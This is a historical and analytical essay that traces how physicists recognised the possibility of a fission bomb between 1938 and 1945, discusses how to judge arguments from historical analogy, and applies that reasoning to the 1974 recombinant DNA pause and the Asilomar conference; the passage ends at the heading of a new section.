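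The physicists at Berkeley learned of fission from the newspapers. As Luis Alvarez recalled in 1967, he read the news in the middle of a haircut and left to tell his colleague Robert Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer "proved" fission impossible, with an argument about the energy barrier that holds a nucleus together. A few hours later Alvarez showed him the pulses from fission on an oscilloscope. Within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power and bombs. A letter from the time supports the last part of Alvarez's account. On 5 February Oppenheimer wrote to a friend in Michigan that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound "might very well blow itself to hell".

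Oppenheimer's mistake is also a reason to be careful with proofs of impossibility. His argument presumably held for the processes physicists knew, in which a small particle escapes through the barrier around the nucleus. It did not apply to fission, in which the whole nucleus changes shape and splits. Oppenheimer dropped the argument as soon as he saw the evidence, as Alvarez had expected a good physicist to do.

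Others remembered being equally quick. Philip Morrison, then a graduate student at Berkeley, recalled many years later that his first reaction was "Bombs". His classmate Robert Wilson remembered thinking of an energy machine. Such recollections probably exaggerate how many people immediately saw a weapon, since nobody asks the physicists who saw only an interesting nucleus about their first reactions. At Caltech, where Oppenheimer also taught, the nuclear physicists heard the news from him and carried on with their work on light elements.

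The earliest printed link between fission and explosives that Badash and colleagues found was in the magazine *Science News Letter* on 11 February, 54 days after Hahn's letter. The article advised readers to discount predictions that the experiments might blow up the world, because producing a neutron took more energy than the fission it caused would release. Rutherford had made the same objection to proton beams. The objection would fail if each fission released the neutrons needed to cause the next.

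### Counting the neutrons

After January, the main question was how many neutrons a fission releases. Fermi guessed that there would be too few to sustain a chain reaction. According to Szilard's *Reminiscences*, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when someone asked what he meant, he put the chance at 10%.

The measurement was awkward because an experimenter has to fire neutrons at uranium to split it, and these swamp the few that come out. Szilard planned to split the uranium with slow neutrons and look for fast ones. He had no post and no grant, so he borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium for his neutron source. On 3 March, he and Walter Zinn saw the fast neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group borrowed the source and found them too. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris reported them in *Nature* on 18 March.

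Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released. If each fission releases ν neutrons, at least 1/ν of them must split another nucleus to keep the reaction going. The Columbia physicists estimated ν at about 2, so at least half the neutrons had to cause another fission, which they thought barely possible. The Paris team estimated 3.5, which lowered the requirement to 29%. The true value is about 2.5, so the requirement is about 40%.

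*Nature* published the French figure on 22 April, after Szilard had tried and failed to persuade the team to hold it back. The American estimates had come out in the *Physical Review* a week earlier, but European physicists seem to have read *Nature* first. The first government moves came very fast:

- On 24 April, two days later, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive.
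- On 26 April, after four days, the British minister for the co-ordination of defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much of Belgium's uranium as they could.
- On 29 April, after seven days, a conference called by the German education ministry decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. Its chairman also banned exports of uranium compounds.

In the Soviet Union, the physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery of fission meant a bomb could be built that would destroy a city out to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres.

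Newspapers had carried the discovery of fission since January, but these histories record no action by any European government for almost three months. Three official steps then followed within a week of the French paper's number. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) credits that paper with setting off the German and British programmes. The threat of war, after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, probably explains why officials listened. It doesn't explain the timing, since the occupation came more than five weeks before the paper, and the letters followed the paper by days. The number was 40% too high, and physicists might have hesitated longer over a correct one.

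The American government had heard even earlier, because the Columbia group knew its results before they were published. In mid-March George Pegram, the group's dean, arranged for Fermi to brief the US Navy. Pegram told the navy that he thought an explosive unlikely, but that the possibility of one with a million times the energy of any known explosive, pound for pound, should be investigated. Smyth writes in his official account that the only outcome was a request to be kept informed. Badash and colleagues found that the navy's engineers also liked the idea of a submarine that needed no air, and that they offered $1,500 to the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which turned down the money but agreed to do the research.

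### Why good physicists doubted a usable bomb

By the end of April 1939, many physicists accepted that a nuclear explosion might be possible, but most of them did not expect one soon. Their main reason was Bohr's suggestion, published in February, that slow neutrons split only the rare isotope uranium-235.

Two isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry would not separate them. A process has to exploit their difference in weight, which for uranium-235 and uranium-238 is only about 1.3%. Since 993 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-238, even a process without losses would need more than 140 kilograms of natural uranium for each kilogram of uranium-235. Nobody had separated even enough uranium-235 to test Bohr's suggestion until the physicist Alfred Nier did so in 1940.

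John Wheeler, who worked with Bohr at Princeton, remembered a discussion that spring in which Bohr ruled out a bomb on these grounds, saying, "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." Wheeler gave the date once as 16 April and once as 16 March, so it is unclear whether Bohr said this before or after the French estimate. Bohr believed that fission had crossed the threshold of possibility but would not cross the threshold of capability. At a meeting of the American Physical Society at the end of April, he insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around.

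Other physicists were thinking of a bomb made of natural uranium, which they expected to weigh tons. Weart says this is why the French team expected industrial power long before weapons, and that they, Bohr and Fermi were right about atomic bombs "as then conceived". The people who were most alarmed also expected a bomb to be heavy. On 31 March Szilard wrote to a colleague that it would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could probably carry one.

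In Britain, the physicist George Thomson thought there was an even chance of making a power source and much less chance of making an explosive, but he thought the government should investigate. Henry Tizard, its chief scientific adviser, thought nobody could make a bomb. Frederick Lindemann of Oxford, who usually disagreed with Tizard, persuaded Winston Churchill to write to the air minister in August with the same advice. When war began in September, British physicists had more urgent work, and research on uranium nearly stopped.

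These doubts were reasonable. Bohr was roughly right about the effort, and those who considered natural uranium were right that it would not make a practical weapon. Their error was to treat a very large effort as impossible and to leave open how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. The idea of a uranium-235 bomb was no secret, but nobody had a sound estimate of the quantity required. Physicists at the April meeting discussed a proposed method of separating the isotope, and on 5 May the *New York Times* reported that a tiny amount of it could wipe out New York.

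### The Einstein letter

In July 1939 Szilard worked out that uranium combined with graphite, which slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, looked promising for a chain reaction. He and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and on 16 July they drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen. Einstein had not heard of a chain reaction before. Szilard later drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, and Einstein signed it.

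The letter was more cautious than its reputation suggests. In the Nuclear Museum's reproduction, Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was probable and that bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". He repeated Szilard's view that such bombs might be too heavy to carry by air. He asked only for someone to keep the government and the physicists in touch, not for public money.

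In mid-August Szilard sent the letter to Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt. Sachs held on to it for about eight weeks and delivered it on 11 October. Roosevelt set up a committee, which met on 21 October. Szilard recalled that the army's representative told the visitors it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner replied politely that, if so, the army's budget could be cut. The officer promised them money for graphite, and $6,000 arrived in the spring of 1940.

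A few days before the committee met, Szilard had tried to borrow $2,000 worth of graphite from Union Carbide, but its research director was unwilling to risk the shareholders' money. Between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, Fermi was studying cosmic rays and, by Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

The letter's importance is therefore debatable. The Nuclear Museum's history of the letter says it led to the Manhattan Project, as the American bomb programme became known. Badash and colleagues think that without constant prodding the letter might have mattered little, and that something else would probably have prompted a bomb project anyway. The programme's slow start supports their view. The letter did lead to funding for the graphite that Fermi measured in 1940, and his results led to the first reactor, but the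 programme was still tiny more than a year after Einstein signed the letter. In June 1940 the committee's chairman dissolved its panel of physicists because he feared that Congress would investigate if the work failed and its advisers turned out to be recent immigrants. Columbia received its first substantial contract, for $40,000, that November.

### Frisch and Peierls

The estimate that changed minds came from Birmingham, where Rudolf Peierls, a theoretical physicist from Berlin, had worked out a general formula for the critical mass in June 1939. He hesitated to publish it but went ahead because a bomb seemed to require separated uranium-235, and he thought it improbable that anyone would undertake the separation. He put no numbers into the formula because the quantities it needed were only roughly known.

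Otto Frisch had by then moved to Birmingham too. In about February 1940, he asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large amount of pure uranium-235. People had been talking about a critical mass of tons, but Frisch and Peierls put rough values into the formula and got about 600 grams, as Reed (2025) recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

Their figure of 600 grams was much too low. Reed gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, nearly 77 times as much, and traces the error to an overestimate of how readily neutrons split uranium-235. Because a sphere's mass depends on the cube of its width, underestimating the width by a factor of a little over four was enough to produce this error. An aeroplane could carry 46 kilograms just as easily, so the error didn't affect their main conclusion about weight, but it made separation look far easier than it was. With the correct value,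 they would have reported that a bomb was possible but needed a much larger factory, and a country that expected invasion might have put the idea aside.

Frisch and Peierls wrote up their reasoning in a memorandum, which the National Archives in London date to March 1940. They estimated that such a bomb would release about as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite, and expected the blast to destroy life over an area that would "probably cover the center of a big city". They described the radioactivity that would follow, and thought the likely number of civilian deaths might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. They called the weapon "practically irresistible", and concluded that the only answer to a German bomb would be the threat of another one. They had no evidence of a German project, but they knew that German physicists had read the same journals. Reed observes that the memorandum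 covered far more ground than Einstein's letter.

Frisch and Peierls needed little new information. Bohr had singled out uranium-235 in February 1939, and Peierls had his formula by June. As far as these accounts show, nobody in Britain or America applied the formula to uranium-235 for another eight months. Some of the delay was sensible, since the measurements were poor, and even the answer Frisch and Peierls got was wrong by a large factor. But physicists could have made a rough estimate in 1939. Those who already believed that separating uranium-235 was hopeless had no reason to work out how much of it they would need.

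The memorandum went to Tizard, who had thought a bomb impossible, and he asked Thomson to form a committee. Its two authors could not join the committee because they were refugees, but they served as consultants. The committee's final report, in the summer of 1941, argued the case well enough to have a strong influence in the United States. Badash and colleagues credit the Birmingham calculation with reviving both the British work and a faltering American project.

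### The reactor and the bomb

During 1941 the American government moved from research to development, and the country entered the war after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December. Enrico Fermi's team had been building a series of experimental piles of uranium and graphite, first in New York and then in Chicago. On 2 December 1942, they started a chain reaction, controlled it and shut it off. Fermi had once considered such a reaction a remote possibility. According to the Department of Energy, Szilard stayed until most people had left, shook Fermi's hand, and told him that the day would go down as a black day in the history of mankind.

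The reactor removed the most basic reason to think that a bomb was impossible, though it did not prove that one would work. It also opened a second route to a bomb. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton had pointed out that neutrons should turn uranium-238 into a new element that would probably split as readily as uranium-235. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of this. Because the new element, plutonium, is chemically different from uranium, chemists could separate the two by ordinary methods. This avoided the need to separate uranium isotopes, which had convinced Bohr in 1939 that a bomb was impractical.

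The Manhattan Project pursued both routes in parallel. Factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, and reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. British scientists joined from 1943, and Frisch and Peierls went to the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Both men watched the first test explosion, of a plutonium device, on 16 July 1945. A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and a plutonium bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later. The programme cost two billion dollars. Badash and colleagues remark that history might have been different if anyone could have predicted that figure in 1939.

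| Step | Date | Days since 19 December 1938 | Who doubted it | What settled the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons turn uranium into barium | 19 December 1938 | 0 | Hahn and Strassmann themselves | Repeated chemical tests, then a physical explanation |
| The nucleus splits in two | 13 January 1939 | 25 | Placzek; Oppenheimer | Large electrical pulses from the fragments |
| Fission might lead to bombs (Szilard's letter) | 25 January 1939 | 37 | Fermi; Frisch | Nothing yet |
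| Fission releases neutrons | 3 March 1939 | 74 | Fermi | Experiments in New York and Paris |
| Each fission releases more than one (French estimate in *Nature*) | 22 April 1939 | 124 | Few by then, though estimates ran from 2 to 3.5 | Agreement between separate teams |
| A bomb could be light enough to deliver | March 1940 | about 450 | Bohr, Tizard and Lindemann; Szilard, if it had to go by air | The Frisch-Peierls estimate, then the British committee's report of 1941 |
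| A chain reaction can sustain itself | 2 December 1942 | 1,444 | Many physicists until at least 1940 | The Chicago reactor |
| A bomb works | 16 July 1945 | 2,401 | Those who thought nobody could make enough material | The test in New Mexico |

### Three very different intervals

The recognition lag was 37 days and the application lag was 2,401 days, or a little over six and a half years. The first good argument that a bomb was practicable was the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, written about 15 months after the discovery. By then nearly a fifth of the application lag had passed, and work on fission had cost very little. An official committee endorsed the argument roughly two and a half years after the discovery.

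The length of each interval depends on the starting date. Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium without knowing it since 1934. Fission was recognized more than four years after their first experiments, and the bomb was built after eleven. For most purposes, December 1938 is the better starting point, because nobody can warn about a phenomenon before it has been identified. But a comparison with another technology has to apply the same rule to both, and for many inventions the date of discovery is much harder to establish.

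The doubts also ended in different ways. Oppenheimer changed his mind within hours because he could see the evidence on an oscilloscope. Once the equipment was ready, a measurement that took one afternoon settled whether fission releases neutrons. Eminent physicists disagreed longest about whether a bomb was practicable. No small experiment could answer that question, since the only decisive test was to build the factories and try. Until then, people had to rely on calculations with uncertain inputs and on their own sense of what a government could manage.

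### What the physics decided and what the war decided

The war played almost no part in the recognition that a chain reaction might be possible, or in the neutron measurements, which cost a few thousand dollars. Dunning, Szilard and Oppenheimer saw the possibility in peacetime, from published or freely shared results, because the size of the energy release made it an obvious question.

The outbreak of war at first slowed the work. It drew physicists in Britain away to other projects and interrupted Soviet research. The fall of France in June 1940 drove the Paris team, perhaps the most advanced in the world on reactors, into exile in England. The United States, at peace until the end of 1941, did nothing to advance the work for much of the first year of the European war.

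The war made an enormous difference to funding. In the second half of the 1930s, according to Badash and colleagues, neither the US Army nor the US Navy spent more than seven million dollars a year on research. At that rate, the two together would have taken more than 140 years to spend the two billion dollars that the bomb project cost. The comparison is rough, because most of the two billion went on construction and production. Still, no peacetime body was offering anything close to that sum, and Union Carbide had declined to lend $2,000 worth of graphite.

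Germany's failure to build a bomb shows that being at war was not enough. It had an army office for nuclear research by the summer of 1939, before any other country, and its scientists had access to the same journals as scientists elsewhere. But in 1940 they measured how much graphite absorbs neutrons, got a value that was much too high, and turned instead to heavy water, which they never had enough of. According to the Nuclear Museum, the programme also had little support from the state. So the threat that had frightened Szilard and Einstein into action was real in 1939 but had faded, without the Americans knowing, by the time their project reached full size.

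Building a bomb also depended on physical facts that money could not change. If each fission had released only one neutron, spending two billion dollars would not have produced a bomb. If a bomb had needed many tons of uranium-235, even the United States could not have made it before the war ended. Because the critical mass was tens of kilograms, a bomb was very expensive, but the richest country in the world could just afford to build one during the war.

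Britain's later programme gives a rough idea of how long it took to build a bomb in peacetime. The British government decided to build one in January 1947 and first tested it in October 1952, nearly six years later, even though it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and knew that a bomb would work. The Americans, who had to work everything out for the first time, took under four years from the shift to development in 1941. Britain was poorer and had other priorities, so the difference was not due to war alone. Still, it suggests that without a war the first bomb would have come years later, although Szilard could have written his letter to Strauss at about the same time.

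## How to tell an informative historical comparison from a misleading one

An informed physicist was alarmed within 37 days of the discovery of fission, and a fission bomb destroyed a city within seven years. Anyone applying those figures to another technology has to show that it resembles fission in the relevant ways. Philosophers and psychologists have worked out what makes an argument from analogy good, and historians have studied how officials make such arguments badly when many lives depend on them.

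An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between a source and a target, and concludes that the target shares some further feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reports that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling good analogical arguments from bad ones. Counting similarities does not work. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes, and in several cases have moons. Adding more similarities would not have strengthened his argument unless at least one of them was relevant to life.

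It is much harder for an analogy to show that an idea is probably true than to show that it deserves investigation. Reid claimed only that it was "not unreasonable" to think other planets were inhabited. In early 1939, a modest case for a chain reaction was enough to justify Szilard and Zinn spending an afternoon counting neutrons, but it would not have justified a forecast that bombs would destroy cities.

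### Causes, relations and critical differences

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that the likenesses between two cases must be causally connected, within the source case, to the feature one wants to infer. Reid's argument fails this test because he gave no reason to think that moons or rotation produce life. Hesse also rejected analogies in which the target lacks something essential to how the source works. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, but the comparison failed when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

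Her causal test is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including a crooked path and the power to melt metals. He guessed correctly that pointed metal, which attracted laboratory electricity, would also attract lightning, although he knew of no cause connecting this property with the other twelve. But he concluded only that someone should try the experiment. An unexplained correlation is a much poorer basis for a decision that nobody can test first.

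Dedre Gentner, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gives most weight to relations in her structure-mapping theory. The things being compared need not look alike as long as they have the same roles in a connected system. An epidemic involves no uranium or neutrons, but each infection causes further infections, and the average number of new cases per case works just as k, the average number of new fissions per fission, does in a reactor. An epidemic would therefore teach someone more about chain reactions than a piece of radium, which is a heavy radioactive metal like uranium but has no chain reaction.

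People tend to recall past cases that resemble the present one on the surface. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had to argue a point by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Each scenario matched a film in its underlying relations. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% otherwise. Experts do better within their own field. If a new technology reminds people of the atomic bomb, they may be responding to surface similarities such as worried scientists and letters to presidents, so the reminder is weak evidence that the two share a mechanism.

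Shared relations can also mislead, so before counting them in favour of a conclusion, one has to know whether they make it more or less likely. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is cold, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold works against life, and the ancient planet was probably the better home for it.

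Paul Bartha's 2010 account deals with this problem best. The person making the argument must first state exactly how the known similarities lead to the feature being inferred in the historical case. There must then be reason to think that the same connection could hold for the new technology and that no critical difference blocks it. A difference is critical only if it involves something the stated connection depends on.

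Geometry gives a clean example. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area? For a rectangle with sides a and b, the proof can use the fact that

√(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2,

with equality only when a = b. The perimeter fixes the right-hand side, so the area ab is largest when the sides are equal. A box with edges a, b and c has faces of area ab, bc and ca, and the product of these three areas is the square of the volume. The same inequality holds for three numbers:

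∛(ab × bc × ca) ≤ (ab + bc + ca)/3.

The surface area fixes the right-hand side, so the volume is largest when all the faces are equal, which makes the box a cube. The extra dimension is an obvious difference, but the proof does not depend on having only two dimensions.

Two nuclear reactions can be alike in many ways and still differ in the feature that makes one of them dangerous. When Cockcroft and Walton split lithium in 1932, a nucleus broke apart, mass turned into energy and newspapers predicted a new age. The same things happened with uranium seven years later. But uranium was dangerous because its fission could sustain a chain reaction, and splitting lithium with a proton beam does not start one.

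The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general template can separate informative comparisons from misleading ones. He thinks each sound analogy depends on a particular fact that holds in both cases, which someone has to check. Galileo saw points of light on the moon just beyond the edge of the sunlit part and inferred that they were mountain tops. He was right because light and shadow behave the same way on the moon as on the earth. If Norton is correct, no checklist can show that a comparison is sound, but a checklist can still help people find the facts they need to check.

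### How officials have used history

While deciding whether to send large forces to Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson wrote himself a note: "To give in = another Munich." At Munich in 1938, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed a year later. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was different. In *Beware of Munich*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (2021) uses the note to show how much an analogy can settle without anyone noticing. In Khong's account, Johnson relied on the comparison to judge how much was at stake, whether fighting was right and whether force would work. He could have examined each of these questions separately.

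Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that American officials used historical analogies to think through their 1965 decisions to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops, as well as to justify them. They drew mostly on the Korean War, but also on Munich and on France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954. Once they had settled on a comparison, they tended to keep it even as evidence against it grew. If Khong is right, examining an analogy early could change the decision as well as its public justification.

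Khong also writes that historical analogies have generally misled policymakers. That may be true, but it is hard to measure because scholars study disastrous decisions more than uneventful, successful ones.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard proposed a method for testing historical analogies. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) sets out the main steps. Officials begin by listing what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone proposes an analogy, they list likenesses and differences, and May advised them to keep talking until they had at least three of each. They also put odds on the possible outcomes and ask what new evidence would change their minds. NASA's history office, in its outline of the method, adds that officials should ask "What is the story?" instead of "What is the problem?"

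The case of a Soviet brigade in Cuba shows why the list of presumptions matters. When President Jimmy Carter learned of the brigade in 1979, his officials took it for a new provocation, although the soldiers had been there for years. Nobody asked when they had arrived, according to The New York Review of Books, and the row helped to kill an arms control treaty.

Neustadt and May's best example of good practice is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade him not to order one quickly. They dropped less helpful comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. The Pearl Harbor comparison worked partly because it concerned only the morality of attacking without warning, so it did not depend on any other likeness between the two cases.

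The procedure is easier to use in a meeting than Bartha's conditions, but it is less strict. Reid's argument about the planets would pass the test of three likenesses, and anyone could also find three differences. However, the procedure makes people separate what they know from what they presume, which the philosophers' tests do not.

### Hindsight, single cases and selection by outcome

Once people know an outcome, hindsight bias makes it seem more predictable than it was. In January 1976, swine flu broke out among army trainees at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Doctors had not seen it in humans since the 1920s, and officials feared another pandemic like that of 1918. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) recounts that more than 40 million Americans received a vaccine and the disease never reappeared. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) calls the government's response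 overwrought. In early 1976, officials knew only that an outbreak had begun, but someone who knows how it ended can easily conclude that they should have known better. A fair critic would ask whether the officials had decided in advance what evidence would make them stop the vaccinations.

The same episode shows that a single case can prove something is possible but is very weak evidence of how often it happens. Reasoning from 1918 alone led officials towards mass vaccination in 1976. In early 2020, reasoning from 1976 alone could have led their successors to do nothing about the coronavirus. According to ProPublica's *Our Goal Should Be to Crush the Curve* (2020), when a reporter asked Harvey Fineberg about the comparison, he pointed out the obvious difference, that no epidemic had followed in 1976.

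A single case also doesn't show what would have happened if people had acted differently. People who draw the usual lesson from Munich assume that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler in 1938, but nobody can test that. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists the missing counterfactual among the limits of reasoning from nuclear history, along with possible biases in the surviving record.

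Selection by outcome means choosing a case because of how it ended. People remember Munich because a world war followed, while concessions that kept the peace rarely become famous. The effect is easy to see with numbers. Suppose someone wants to know whether half of all well-informed alarms about new technologies come true, or only one in twenty. If they pick an alarm at random and it turns out to have come true, the first guess gains a good deal, because

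(1/2) / (1/20) = 10,

so that result is ten times as likely under the first guess as under the second. But if they take the alarm from a history of the atomic bomb, it was certain to have come true under either guess, and the ratio is 1. The fission story is therefore no evidence at all about how often alarms come true. It remains very good evidence about how a discovery can turn into a weapon.

### Questions for judging a threshold

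Anyone comparing a new technology with fission, or with any other famous case, can use these accounts to draw up a short list of questions:

- **Which mechanism made the source case dangerous, and is it present in the target?** Hesse and Bartha both require an answer to this, and a general resemblance is not enough.
- **Are the two cases at the same stage?** Someone who compares a laboratory result with a finished weapon is confusing the threshold of possibility with the threshold of capability.
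- **Which steps are still missing?** Neustadt and May would add whether anyone knows that these steps can be taken or merely presumes it.
- **Did someone choose the case because of how it ended?** If so, it cannot support a probability.
- **Do other cases agree?** They should include some that people picked without regard to the outcome.
- **Would a known difference reverse the conclusion?** If so, the difference may teach more than the likenesses do.

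If the mechanism is absent, the comparison fails and the remaining questions about it hardly matter. The technology could still be dangerous for some other reason, but showing that would require a separate argument.

### The call to pause some genetic experiments

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, an instructor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack telephoned Berg and urged him not to do it. He later compared the situation with the days before the atom bomb, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

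Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to *Nature* and *Science* that called the dangers of such work "immense". They never sent it because they feared that the laboratory's director, James Watson, would retaliate (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). The case study *The Asilomar Conference* reports that Berg talked to colleagues and friends about the hazards and decided not to go on.

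Within three years, joining DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA had become much easier. Other scientists began asking for the materials to do what Berg had given up, and he told a reporter that he "was really shocked", according to Time's *Doomsday*. The National Academy of Sciences put him in charge of a committee.

On 26 July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Baltimore and Watson, published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also called for research on the hazards, guidelines and an international meeting. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".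 The magazine *Distillations* describes the pause as a response to the recent past, including the atomic bomb and the use of napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam.

### Fission and recombinant DNA, as of July 1974

Fission was dangerous because it multiplies itself and because each event releases a great deal of energy. Bacteria multiply too, and *E. coli* can pass genes to other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The signatories feared this kind of spread, so the two cases were alike in an important way. But in 1974 biologists didn't know the value of k, which here would be the average number of new carriers that each carrier of an altered bacterium produces outside the laboratory, or whether the bacterium would make a carrier ill. In January 1939, physicists already knew how much energy one fission releases and lacked only the number of neutrons.

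The nearest match in the history of fission is therefore the period before the neutron measurements of March 1939. Researchers had already put frog and fruit fly DNA into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria copied it, but nobody had shown that this could cause a disaster. The cases differed in access, however, because several groups were already planning such experiments with ordinary laboratory equipment. If the danger had been real, many people could have caused a disaster from the start.

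For an accident to become an epidemic, an altered bacterium would still have had to escape, survive in people or animals, keep its added gene, cause disease and spread. The signatories thought this was conceivable but had little data on any of these steps. A weapon would also have required someone who wanted to make one.

Biologists thought of the bomb because physicists had built it and governments had used it, so it was a case chosen by its outcome. Napalm and Agent Orange have the same defect, and all three were weapons that people used on purpose, which makes them a poor guide to laboratory accidents. Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain* fed public fears, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and a novel is even worse material to reason from. Microbiologists' long experience with dangerous germs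 was a much better comparison. They already had facilities for containing highly infectious organisms, and their experience favoured working carefully over giving up the work.

Two known differences between the 1939 and 1974 cases affect what to do. In 1939 Szilard feared that Germany would deliberately build a bomb, and physicists could not stop it by keeping quiet. In 1974 biologists feared an accident, so every laboratory that paused reduced the risk, whatever the others did. A pause therefore made more sense for the biologists than secrecy had for the physicists. Also, counting neutrons could not set off a bomb, but an experiment to test whether a new organism is dangerous might release it, so biologists had reason to arrange containment before running one.

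On this evidence, the comparison with fission supported a short, limited pause and some research on spread and disease, but not a prediction of catastrophe. The signatories reached much the same position. That position is easier to reach now that we know no epidemic followed. Pollack and Sambrook had similar facts in 1971 and were far more alarmed.

### Asilomar and the argument about it

On 24 February 1975, some 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Sixteen of them were journalists (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). By the time they left, the participants had agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards.

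*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the meeting's summary statement, proposed four levels of containment, matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking. The highest required air locks, showers and treatment of all waste. The organisers put most trust in using bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory, which is a way of keeping k below 1 if they escape. The statement ruled out some experiments, including those with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The organisers wanted strict rules at first and looser ones as knowledge improved, and they thought many of the hazards might prove smaller than they suspected.

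The hazards of recombinant DNA turned out smaller than first estimated. By 1978 researchers had carried out more than 250 investigations with it, and members of Berg's committee had sharply lowered their estimate of the risk. By about 1982 the federal committee that oversaw the research had done most of its job, and local institutions handled the rest.

A clean record over 250 investigations is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 1.2% of them had been capable of causing harm, the chance of seeing none would still have been

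(1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If the hazard were one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no harm would have been over 97%. Confidence that the work is safe also has to rest on what biologists learned about how the altered bacteria behave, and on the far larger number of experiments since.

Some people regard the affair as a warning against alarm. Victor McElheny, a journalist who has covered molecular biology since the early 1960s, described the events around Asilomar as a precarious time for the life sciences. In *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), he urged scientists not to let irrationality derail the debate on gene editing in the same way. Berg himself said in a March 1977 television interview that the pause had been right in its time and place, but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

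Others regard Asilomar as a success because the research went ahead under rules that changed with the evidence. Pollack and Cobb credit the debate with preparing the way for measures that make the technology safe to use. The lack of accidents under the strict rules doesn't show which view is right, because there would have been none whether the containment worked or there was nothing dangerous to contain. The later record is more helpful because no epidemic followed when the rules were loosened, which suggests that the original danger was small.

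That does not make the pause a mistake, because Berg's committee could not have known in 1974 what the next eight years would show. The committee asked for a delay in certain experiments while people found out more, although this would hold back some research. It never announced that a threshold had been crossed, so "false alarm" is a poor description of its letter in *Science*, though a fair one of Pollack and Sambrook's unsent letter.

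Another criticism is that the scientists at Asilomar worried about the wrong thing. Pollack and Cobb complain that the concerns there were purely technical, and that nobody really challenged whether such experiments were legitimate at all. Biological weapons received even less attention. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the statement accompanying the final declaration mentioned them only weakly. The Soviet Union sent three respected scientists who hid their links to its secret weapons work. It planned to use recombinant DNA in that work, despite the treaty banning biological weapons.

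Comparison with the bomb might have helped the biologists at Asilomar consider weapons. Szilard's main fear in 1939 was a secret programme in a hostile state. The difference between the two cases that made the biologists' pause sensible does not apply to that danger, because a government that wants a weapon gains when its rivals stop. The biologists could not have known who their Soviet guests worked for, but they could have asked whether some government might want to make deliberately what they feared making by accident. Asilomar's caution about accidents was reasonable, and that danger proved small, but its treatment of weapons was closer to a missed warning.

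## Other technologies to compare, including dangers that never arrived

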